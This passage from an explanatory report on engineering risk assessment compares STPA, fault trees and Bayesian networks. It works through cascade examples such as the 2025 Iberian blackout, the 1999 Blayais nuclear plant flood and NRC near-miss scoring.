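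STPA is a less direct way to find the shared flood risk. An analyst could think of a flood when asking why the generators might not respond to a start signal, and again when studying the nitrogen valves. Someone would still have to notice that the same flood risk appeared in both places, as they would when comparing the rows of an FMEA. It makes sense to use a fault tree to check the backups and STPA to check the decisions about when and how to use them.

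### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Some of the strongest claims for STPA come from the people who developed it. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) argued that fault trees and other traditional methods overlook flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between parts. This is too strong if it means that a fault tree cannot contain them, since an analyst could easily add "the crew moves the trailers too late" to the tree for Crosby. STPA, however, prompts the analyst to consider it. Thomas also wrote that STPA had no formal structure and that people had applied it ad hoc, so results from before 2012 may be weak evidence about the method as people use it now.

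Falzone and Thomas (2021) reported a Google pilot study in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to look for ways a service could become unreliable. The engineers found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) briefly summarizes the study.

This is a promising result for a small team, but it doesn't show that STPA is better than another method. The claim about the incidents is a judgement made with hindsight. Mylius doesn't mention a second team that spent the same time on an FMEA or an ordinary design review, or a count of false leads. Thomas, one of the study's two authors, helped develop STPA and co-wrote its handbook, so a team without a developer's help might find less.

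Falzone and Sloss describe in more detail one of Google's cases, involving a program they call the rightsizer, which automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. The unsafe instruction was a reduction below what a service needed. Engineers had focused heavily on the formula that set the new limit, but less on the complicated measurements that went into it. In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure for an important service that was much too low, and it calculated a new limit as designed. Google had added a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the reduction took effect and caused a major outage.

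An FMEA of the rightsizer might have missed this because the program did not fail. But a HAZOP team could have found it by applying "less" to the usage figure, so the case does not show that only STPA would have worked. Falzone and Sloss also don't make clear whether the analysts found the problem before the outage or already knew about it. If they already knew, the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

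The two authors report that Google's analyses have found hundreds of scenarios, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. They do not estimate how many of these scenarios would have led to an outage, or how many Google's older methods would have found. Thomas is also the first author of *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration published in 2024, so that report is not independent of the method's developers either.

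To compare the methods fairly, organisers would give similar teams the same documents and the same number of hours, and have each team use a different method. The system should have a history of accidents that the organisers know and the teams do not. The organisers could then count the real causes each team found and the hours it spent on false leads. They would need several teams for each method, because teams that use the same method can also produce different lists.

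### Labour, probabilities and when to stop

The most practical objection to STPA is the amount of work it takes. *STPA for program management* (2025), a slide presentation, describes its use on a project to collect training material about generative AI. Three people met for about an hour a week for about four months, roughly 50 hours in all, to analyse a control structure with only a handful of boxes. A chemical plant's control structure would have many more. Learning the method also takes time, though Mylius thinks a few weeks would be enough for someone already working in system safety.

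Mylius replies that a team can begin with the worst losses, reuse much of the work later, and fix defects while doing so is still cheap. The Google pilot partly supports this. If the two engineers worked half-time, they spent about five engineer-months, which is little compared with the cost of four major outages at a company of that size. The effort might not be worthwhile for a small firm with few serious accidents to prevent. In the podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google engineers discuss adapting the "pure" method to make it more efficient, so even an enthusiastic user found the original too laborious.

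Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be more suitable where data are scarce and an accident would have no precedent. Arkema's analysis gives this some support, because the team's numerical credits made the plant look safer than it was. Yet an organisation with hundreds of scenarios needs some idea of how likely they are to decide sensibly which to deal with first.

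A rough range is often enough. Suppose again that a disabling flood comes to Crosby once in 2,000 years, and that the chance of the crew moving the trailers too late is between 10% and 50%. That gives a loss of cooling between once in 20,000 years and once in 4,000 years. Even once in 20,000 years is more frequent than the once in 33,000 years from ordinary power cuts, so the late move deserves attention first.

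It is also hard to know when an STPA is finished. The third stage has a clear end because it asks four questions about each instruction, so 20 instructions make 80 questions. But there is no fixed number of reasons why someone might give an unsafe instruction, and the analysts decide which people and machines to include in the diagram. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, therefore claim too much when they describe STPA's output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss".

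Mylius answers that the coverage of an unstructured method is even harder to check. This is a good point, because a reviewer can see from an STPA which instructions the team examined and which it skipped. But this does not help with a controller who is missing from the diagram, such as the officials who reopened Highway 90. A team could reasonably stop when it has answered all four questions for every instruction and new scenarios only lead to requirements it has already written down. Fault trees have a similar problem, since the analysts must decide how far down to go. Arkema's team did not use a fault tree, but it made the same kind of choice when it stopped at "loss of power".

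## Calculating chains of failure within and between systems

After tracing a scenario, such as a flood that disables both the main power supply and its backup, an assessor estimates how often it would happen. This is difficult mainly because the probability of each step must be conditional on the steps before it.

### A flood in an event tree

Suppose that a river floods a hospital in 1 year out of 100, and that half of these floods cut off grid power. The backup generator fails in 1 out of 100 monthly tests. An assessor who puts the test result into an event tree gets:

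0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years.

But the tests took place on dry days, and the generator is in the basement. If the same flood disables it with a probability of 0.4, the result is:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years.

The hospital now loses all power forty times as often. Better maintenance would hardly help, because the generator would be under water even if it had passed every test.

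The 0.4 also needs checking, because it should be the probability that the generator fails given both the flood and the loss of grid power. Suppose that 40% of floods are deep, and that the generator fails in all of these and in no others. Deep floods cut off grid power 80% of the time and shallow ones 30% of the time, which still averages 50%. The annual probability that the hospital loses both supplies is then 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0032, or about once in 310 years. The 0.4 is correct for floods in general but too low for floods that also cut off the grid, because most of those are deep.

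### Several causes at once

An event tree starts from one event, but a storm can bring down power lines whether or not the river floods. A Bayesian network can include both routes. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a table for each event that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Leaving flood depth aside, the hospital's network might use these figures:

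- A severe storm occurs in 5% of years, and 20% of such storms cause a flood. There are no other floods.
- A storm cuts off grid power 50% of the time with a flood and 30% of the time without one.
- The generator fails 40% of the time in a flood and 1% of the time otherwise.

The two routes to a total loss of power then add up:

- Storm with a flood: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 a year.
- Storm without a flood: 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00012 a year.

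The network can also be used during a storm, with the probabilities updated as news arrives. Before anyone knows whether the river has flooded, the generator has an 8.8% chance of failing. If the grid then goes down, that probability rises to 12.5% because the outage is evidence of a flood, although the outage itself does not damage the generator. A report that the basement is dry lowers the probability to 1%.

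Engineers use the same method for accidents that spread between industrial units, as in *Domino Effect Analysis Using Bayesian Networks* by Khakzad, Khan and colleagues (2013). The method's main practical limit is the size of its probability tables. An event with three possible causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, few of which analysts will have data for. Analysts often shorten the table by assuming that each cause acts independently, but this removes the combinations they were looking for. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, in which a failure makes its own cause worse. Analysts have to divide the loop into time steps and redraw the events for each one.

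### Fires that spread and slopes that stay weak

At an industrial site, heat or blast from one accident can damage a neighbouring tank and cause another accident, which engineers call escalation. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the vapour exploded, and the fire spread to more than 20 other tanks. Engineers screen for escalation using thresholds, and assume that neighbouring equipment will survive heat or blast below them. Typical thresholds for an ordinary storage tank are heat of about 15 kilowatts per square metre for at least ten minutes, or a blast pressure of about 22 kilopascals, about a fifth of atmospheric pressure. Pressurised tanks have thicker walls and usually get a higher heat threshold.

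These thresholds can mislead an assessor who checks one fire at a time. Heat from a fire falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a fire that produces 15 kilowatts per square metre at 30 m produces about 8.4 at 40 m, and a tank at that distance passes the check. If a second fire of the same size starts 40 m from the same side of the tank, the total is nearly 17 and the tank no longer passes. Duration also matters, because a tank may withstand the heat for a quarter of an hour, which is long enough for a fire crew to start cooling it if the first explosion hasn't broken the water main.

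Some links act much more slowly, such as the weakening of slopes by the 2015 Nepal earthquake. In *Cascading land surface hazards as a nexus in the Earth system* (2025), a review in *Science*, Yanites and colleagues describe how one event can change the land in ways that make further hazards more likely long afterwards. An assessor therefore has to add up the extra risk over time. Suppose an earthquake causes an average of 0.2 extra landslides on a mountain road in the first year, and that this number halves every year. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on, which approaches 0.4. An assessment that covers only the first year would miss half of the expected extra landslides.

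### How far a cascade is likely to go

When a system has thousands of parts, nobody can draw every chain. A branching model replaces the chains with a single number, m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure causes m others on average, those cause m² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), as long as m is less than 1.

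The average total is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 20 at m = 0.95. At m = 1 the average is infinite, although every cascade in the model still ends eventually. When m is above 1, some cascades never end.

The average can be a poor guide to the size of a typical cascade. At m = 0.9, cascades average 10 failures. But if the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 41% of cascades stop after the first failure and more than half stop by the second. About 1 cascade in 60 has 100 or more failures, and these account for roughly a third of all failures.

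This makes m hard to estimate from a short record. If 100 initial failures led to 300 others, the 400 failures caused 300 between them, so the estimate of m is 300/400 = 0.75. But a record of 50 cascades at m = 0.9 has about a 42% chance of containing none with 100 or more failures. An assessor whose record lacked these large cascades would probably underestimate m, and when m is near 1, a small error in it makes a large difference to the expected total number of failures.

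The model also leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know. It gives every failure the same chance of spreading, whether the part is a household fuse or a main transformer. It keeps m constant, although a real system usually weakens as parts fail and may strengthen when operators intervene. It also assumes an unlimited number of parts, does not track time, and includes no outside events that strike many parts together. It is better suited to comparing this year's cascades with last year's on the same grid than to predicting the next one.

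### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations and communications systems depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, using the Italian blackout of 2003 as their example. Their model has two networks of equal size, and each node in one depends on a single node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. The team removed some nodes at random and followed the failures back and forth between the networks until they stopped.

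In the simplest version, the links within each network are random and each node has k of them on average. A single network keeps a large working cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial removal. The interdependent pair needs about 2.46/k. With four links per node:

- A single network loses its large cluster when 75% of the nodes are gone.
- The pair collapses when about 39% of the nodes in one network are gone.

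The pair also collapses suddenly, whereas a single network shrinks gradually. Just above the threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work together, and just below it almost none do. If power and communication networks behaved like this, an operator might get little warning before the collapse.

The main objection is that a node in the model fails because it has lost its connections, whereas a power line often fails because current from another line, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away, has overloaded it. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) compared the model with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its communications. In all but the most extreme case, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because communications let operators control the grid during a cascade. Real networks also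 have batteries and nodes that do not depend on another network. Later work by some of the model's original team found that the collapse becomes gradual when enough nodes can work alone.

The 2010 result is therefore a good reason to look for dependence in both directions, but its thresholds should not be used in a safety assessment of a real grid. An assessor would do better to find out how long each telephone exchange can run on its batteries and which power stations need the exchange before those batteries run out.

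### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, mostly related to voltage.

Operators control voltage partly with reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Power lines have a similar effect because they absorb less reactive power when they carry less power.

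The trade magazine account POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's presentation give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two periods of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. Operators damp them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and some small generators disconnect |
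| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect: 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect: 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

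The operators' response to the oscillations was itself a trigger. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the response damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Each plant that then disconnected raised the voltage further and made the next disconnection more likely. Bialek's slides *Iberian blackout* (2026) describe the direct cause as "overlooked interactions between power system oscillations and voltage stability". An interaction matrix would have shown this in the row for damping an oscillation and the column for high voltage. An assessor who listed only faults as triggers would have left out that row.

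The three main losses give a rough idea of how the cascade grew. The Badajoz loss was about 2.0 times the size of the Granada loss, and the third loss was 1.3 times the size of the Badajoz loss. In a branching model, ratios above 1 mean that the cascade may not stop until no plants are left to fail. The comparison is loose because the rising voltage affected all the plants at once, and the third loss was not simply a result of the second. The model would also have left out the timing, which was 19 seconds between the first two losses and about one second between the second and third.

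That was too fast for Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because staff switched them on by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip, and could not reconnect it in time.

### What the planning checks had covered

European operators' main security test for the grid is a rule called N−1, under which the grid must keep working after the loss of any one important element, such as a line or a generator. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations that morning had found the system N−1 secure. They were probably right about single losses, but the rule does not cover cases where one loss makes others more likely.

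Several other checks and plans dealt with part of the problem:

| Check or plan | What it covered | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N−1 | Loss of any one important element | Many plants disconnecting in turn as voltage rose |
| Voltage limit | Voltage on the 400 kV grid up to 435 kV | Plants that disconnected below the limit |
| Protocol for oscillations | Damping the swings | The danger from higher voltage afterwards |
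| Daily scheduling of power stations | Whether enough stations would be available to control voltage | Stations that absorbed less reactive power than expected |
| Automatic load shedding | A fall in frequency after a loss of generation | A rapid rise in voltage |

The voltage limit gave little protection because some plants disconnected before the grid reached it. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kV, below both Spain's 435 kV limit and Portugal's 420 kV limit. The last readings near Badajoz, between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, were also below Spain's limit. The final investigation found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

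Another possible reason is that the voltage was higher on the plants' side of the transformers. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, gives this as the most likely explanation for the first disconnections. The equipment that adjusts these transformers was probably too slow for such a rapid rise. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) also places the overvoltage at collector substations, which connect groups of renewable plants to the main grid. An assessor who looked only at the main grid would have drawn the system boundary in the wrong place.

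On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but decided the next morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that its daily scheduling calculations always assumed that other companies' generators met their obligations. The panel found, however, that some conventional generators had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required.

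Even full compliance with the rules would not have justified the assumption. According to EPRI, the rules allowed each conventional generator to miss its voltage-control requirement for up to 25% of each hour. Bialek counts ten conventional power stations that were supporting the voltage that day. If each had met the requirement exactly 75% of the time, and their lapses were independent, all ten would have met it at once only 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time. The operator could have calculated how much support would remain if two or three of them fell short.

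The companies involved disagree about where the main fault lay, and each side has an interest in the answer. Red Eléctrica's account draws attention to the generators. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, which emphasises how few voltage-controlling units the operator had scheduled, the lowest number in 2025, and the more than one hundred manual switching actions that morning. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control within the Spanish system, which covers both sides' complaints.

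Event trees with only two branches for each safeguard, success and failure, leave out the case where a safeguard works but makes another problem worse. Load shedding, which automatically disconnects customers to correct a shortage of generation, may have done this on 28 April. It worked as designed, which would count as success, but the grid still collapsed. Disconnecting customers also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. Bialek concludes that this tended to raise the voltage, while EPRI says only that it may have. An accurate tree would have needed a third branch for this outcome.

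The panel also used simulations to test possible remedies. POWER reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. This is evidence against the popular explanation that a lack of inertia caused the blackout, though it comes from a model the panel built after the event.

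ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind. The whole cascade was new to continental Europe, but its parts were familiar. EPRI notes that high voltage had disconnected generators and customers in Spain in earlier years. The official incident classification scale did little to help people recognise the danger. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but an overvoltage must last more than 30 seconds to count on the scale. The oscillations before the blackout did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

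Dependence between networks mattered most after the collapse. Voice communications failed at some generators and local distribution companies, which slowed the restoration. Attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Spain's competition regulator has since warned that the restoration process has never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

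### Cascades on a global scale

Researchers who study global catastrophes have much less data but face the same problem of finding the right conditional probabilities. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that the field has focused too much on enormous eruptions that could cool the planet. Moderate eruptions are far more frequent and could also do worldwide harm if they interrupted trade or communications where many routes meet. The authors identify seven such places, including the Strait of Malacca, Taiwan and the Mediterranean, where volcanoes lie near shipping lanes, undersea cables or important factories.

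Their main comparison is between two eruptions. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about a hundred times larger but did less than a fifth as much economic damage. Two eruptions cannot establish a general rule, and economic cost leaves out other harm, such as the hundreds of people Pinatubo killed. But they do show that the size of an eruption is a poor basis for screening.

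Moderate eruptions could cost more per year on average than enormous ones, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose an enormous eruption occurs once in 1,000 years and costs $10 trillion, an average of $10 billion a year. Suppose also that moderate eruptions near the seven places occur once in 20 years, and 1 in 10 of them closes an important route at a cost of $2.5 trillion. That averages $12.5 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the 1-in-10 chance of a closure, which can't be estimated from a route's closeness to a volcano alone because it also depends on the wind, the depth of the cables and how easily ships can go another way.

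Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) examine a slower chain in *Double catastrophe*. One proposal for limiting global warming is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a pandemic or a nuclear war left nobody able to do so, temperatures would quickly rise towards the level they would have reached without the spraying, and the survivors would have little capacity to adapt. Baum and colleagues include human extinction among the plausible worst cases, though they say the outcome is difficult to predict.

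In this case, the safeguard creates a hazard that appears when the safeguard stops. The risk also grows the longer people depend on it. If a catastrophe severe enough to stop the spraying has a probability of 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Baum and colleagues argue that the decision about spraying depends on whether a global catastrophe is more likely from this double event or from climate change alone.

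Parker and Irvine (2018) argue in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that spare equipment, kept by several powerful countries, could prevent a sudden stop in all but the most extreme catastrophes. This is persuasive for a terrorist attack or a local disaster, because another country could take over before much warming occurred. It does not answer Baum and colleagues, whose scenario begins with one of the extreme catastrophes that Parker and Irvine exclude. A single war or pandemic would be a common cause of failure if it left none of those countries able to fly their spare aircraft.

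## Searching records, near misses and simulations for unlisted triggers

Every cascade calculation starts from an event that someone has already listed. To find unlisted triggers, an assessor can examine old tsunami deposits, near misses and simulations with unusual assumptions, or have a team look for ways to cause harm. The 1999 flood at the Blayais nuclear plant is a useful first example of a near miss because some countries acted on it and others did not.

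### The storm at Blayais

Blayais has four reactors on the bank of the Gironde estuary, 50 km north-west of Bordeaux. Engineers set the design flood level at 5.02 m above the French sea-level datum by adding a storm surge (the rise in the sea caused by wind and low air pressure) to the highest tide. The dyke round the site was 5.2 m high facing the estuary and 4.75 m on the other sides, according to *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, an early account by IPSN, France's nuclear safety institute.

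On the evening of 27 December, winds of about 180 to 200 km/h drove waves over the dyke. The water was only about 30 cm deep at the worst corner of the site, but it poured through loose covers into service trenches and ran along underground galleries to Units 1 and 2. It burst open a fire door and disabled two of the four pumps that supplied Unit 1's essential cooling water. The operator, Electricité de France (EDF), also had to treat some of the emergency cooling pumps at both units as unavailable. The storm had already cut several power lines, and flooded roads and fallen trees kept people from reaching the site until about 2 am.

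The fuel was never close to melting. A separate system with three pumps, any one of which was enough, kept cooling Unit 1. IPSN estimated that if this system had failed, the operators would still have had more than ten hours to act.

The main omission was waves. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) reports that the designers had not considered high waves on top of high water, although one storm can cause both. The tide that night was moderate, with a coefficient of 77 on a French scale that goes up to 120.

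EDF already knew the dyke was too low. A recalculation in 1998 had raised the design flood level to 5.46 m, and EDF planned to build the dyke up to 5.7 m in 2000 but put the work off until 2002. The regional regulator wrote to EDF four weeks before the flood to ask about the delay. The flood at Blayais therefore combined a trigger that nobody had listed with a weakness that EDF had identified but not yet fixed.

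### Who changed their plants

The old French rule covered five sources of flooding: rivers, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. After 1999 the reviewers added eight more, including waves, heavy rain on the site, rising groundwater and burst cooling pipes. They combined these into 21 hazards and checked France's 19 nuclear sites against them. Vial and Rebour give the results:

- At 10 sites, water could flood the ground on which the reactor buildings stand.
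- At 9 sites, a flood or storm could cut off grid power.
- At 8 sites, it could block the roads.
- At all 19, debris could clog the cooling water intake.

EDF sealed the basements at every plant, raised some of the dykes, and wrote procedures for a flood that affects several reactors at once. The Carnegie Endowment puts the cost at 110 million euros over seven years. Belgium reassessed its seven reactors in 2006 and 2007, but had not made all the recommended changes by 2011. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants.

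It is hard to tell how well the French changes worked. World Nuclear News' *French nuclear plant weathers storm* (2010) reports that Blayais ran normally through France's worst storm in over a decade, but this is weak evidence unless the water was as high as in 1999. The 2009 incident at Cruas, where vegetation cut off the service water, happened two years after the review ended. The reviewers had identified that hazard at every site, so listing it was not enough to prevent the incident.

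Repairs can also create a new route for the water. In January 2000 IPSN warned that the measures to protect Units 1 and 2 might leave Units 3 and 4 more exposed, through openings that nobody had yet found.

### What records leave out

Archives and sediment layers can extend a short record by centuries, as the deposits from the tsunami of 869 did in Japan. Searching an archive may take a historian a few weeks, while drilling for deposits takes longer and can miss them. Erosion also removes evidence, and a layer of sand may show that a wave came ashore but not what caused it.

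Measuring instruments give better detail but may fail during the extreme events an assessor most needs to measure. Before the Blayais flood, the highest reading at the nearest tide gauge was 4.12 m, in 1979. On 27 December 1999 the gauge reached 4.46 m, and then every gauge on the estuary stopped working. An analyst who took 4.46 m as the peak could underestimate the worst storm on record.

A record of sea levels can also leave out their causes. The French method for coastal sites counts every abnormally high sea level as a surge, whatever produced it, and assumes that an extreme surge covers the effects of a tsunami. That may be adequate for choosing the height of a wall, but it would not help someone design a warning system, because a storm is visible days ahead and a tsunami is not. An assessor who wants to find triggers should check what caused each unusual reading.

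### Scoring near misses

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has scored near misses at nuclear plants since 1979. Its web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two kinds of score. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

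Suppose a broken generator raises the core damage frequency from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, and nobody notices for three months. The score is:

(5 − 1)/100,000 × 0.25 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The threshold for a fault is 1 in a million, so this one would count as a precursor.

Hunter (2025) reports in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dropped 141 at the first screening and studied the other 24. There were 10 precursors that year, eight of which came from inspection findings. Over the decade from 2015 there were 74, and two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk. An assessor with only a few years of data could easily have neither event in the record.

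The programme is good at finding combinations of ordinary faults. Analysts check whether two pieces of equipment were out of service at the same time, an overlap that a plant might miss if it investigated each fault separately. They can also compare plants. Emergency generators accounted for 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record, although the rise is small enough to be due to chance.

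The programme is less suited to finding rare triggers from outside the plant. Only 5 of the 74 precursors had natural causes, mostly hurricanes and high winds. The scores also come from a PSA, so they leave out any route to core damage that the PSA omits. Hunter reports that the programme identified no new ways for components to fail. This is fair evidence that engineers know how pumps and generators break, but weak evidence about a flood or volcanic eruption that no plant experienced in those ten years.

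The threshold can also exclude an interesting cascade. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and damaged a second transformer. This cut part of the safety equipment off from the grid, and a generator had to take over. Meanwhile a fault in the water controls cooled the reactor too much and set off an emergency signal. The event was excluded because it scored 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas in July was included with a score of only 4 in a million, because the threshold for such events varies between plants. The rejected reports are therefore also worth reading when looking for secondary triggers.

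This method mainly requires a PSA for each plant and analysts who can use it. A smaller organisation could do a rough version by recording how many safeguards were left after each incident. Both versions depend on people reporting their mistakes.

### Making a past event worse

Gordon Woo, a catastrophe risk researcher, recommends starting with a real event and asking how it could have turned out worse. Psychologists call this a downward counterfactual (Woo, 2025, *Downward Counterfactuals*). In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo (2019) argues that a catalogue of past events may be too short to contain the extremes. Analysts already add imagined scenarios to fill the gap, but these have often missed disasters as well.

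Blayais shows how an assessor might do it:

| What happened | A worse version | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tide coefficient was 77 | It is 105, as on 22 January 2000 | How much more water crosses the dyke |
| One main power line stayed up for Units 1 and 3 | The storm cuts that line too | Whether water can reach the generators |
| Two of Unit 1's four essential pumps flooded | All four flood | How long the reactor can do without them |
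| The road reopened at about 2 am | It stays blocked for two days | Whether the plant has enough staff and fuel |

The first row requires only a different date, but the others require more damage, and the assessor should work out whether the higher tide would cause that damage.

An assessor who imagines enough changes can turn any minor storm into a catastrophe, so it helps to change one thing at a time and give each change a rough probability. Suppose a storm like the recorded one comes once in 100 years, one in five such storms meets a much higher tide, and one in four of those also cuts the last power line. All three then happen together once in 2,000 years (1/100 × 1/5 × 1/4), which is frequent enough to deserve a proper study. If it took six more unlikely changes to reach core damage, the assessor would have less reason to worry.

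This method probably takes the least effort, since a small group can do it in an afternoon with a good accident report. It tends to miss anything that does not resemble a past event, and what it finds also depends on who takes part. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* points out that there are no databases of natural hazards compounded by human factors, and that few geoscientists read social science. A group of flood engineers might consider a higher tide at Blayais but never ask about the high-water alarm. The alarm reached Unit 4 at about 10 pm, but the staff there apparently did not pass it on to the other units, so Unit 1 shut down later than it should have.

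### Simulating many versions

In an exploratory simulation, the assessor gives each uncertain assumption a wide range instead of a best estimate. The assessor can then run a computer model thousands of times with different values and look for what the bad results have in common. For a coastal plant, the assumptions might include the tide, the wind direction, the wave height and when someone closes the flood doors.

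Ten assumptions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, so assessors often run a random sample. If 1% of the combinations lead to a flood, 1,000 random runs will almost certainly include some of them. If only 1 in 10,000 does, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of including none.

Climate scientists have the same problem with extreme weather, which takes a lot of computing to simulate in large numbers. One solution is to take a simulation that produced a moderate storm and rerun it from shortly before the storm formed, with tiny changes. Some of the new versions will be severe. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) examines how far back to go. Changes made too late have no time to grow, but if they are made too early, the storm may never form.

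Rerunning moderate storms can greatly reduce the amount of weather a scientist has to simulate. To see about ten storms of a kind that comes once in 1,000 years, they would have to simulate 10,000 years. Rerunning 100 moderate storms 20 times each, for a week at a time, takes 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years. But the extra storms are not a random sample, so the scientist has to weight them before using them to estimate a frequency.

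Running more simulations will not reveal a trigger that the model's physics leaves out. TEPCO's 145 tsunami simulations varied the details of known earthquakes, so they could not have produced a landslide. A model of the Gironde without waves would have had a similar gap, however many storms it included.

### A team whose job is to cause harm

An organisation can also give a separate team a harmful outcome and ask it to work out how that outcome could happen. The team needs access to the site and its documents, and should not include the people who designed the safeguards. It does not have to start from a list of hazards or show that the sequence of events it finds is likely.

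At Blayais, a team might have been asked to find ways to flood Unit 1's pumps. Walking round the site, the team could have seen that the trench covers were not watertight, and the drawings would have shown where the galleries led. Without needing to predict the storm, the team could then have worked backward to anything that might put 30 cm of water on the ground, such as a wave, a burst pipe or a cloudburst.

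This kind of search takes skilled people weeks, and the report may be too sensitive to share with other plants that have the same weakness. Such teams tend to prefer quick, clever attacks and may overlook slow changes such as corrosion or a fall in staffing. A team that finds nothing may only have run out of time. If a good team has a 30% chance of finding a particular route, two such teams working independently would both miss it 49% of the time.

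Someone also has to connect the results with the rest of the safety work. The NRC reports on plant security separately, in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In 2024 inspectors made a security finding at the Millstone plant with the same severity grade as most of that year's precursors. The precursor programme left it out because the finding did not increase the risk of core damage. That is consistent with the programme's purpose, but an assessor who read only the precursor reports would miss it.

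### The collapse of Anak Krakatau

On the evening of 22 December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea between Java and Sumatra, causing a tsunami that killed at least 437 people. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Child of Krakatoa Awakes* explains that people had no advance warning because there was no earthquake, which normally alerts them to a tsunami.

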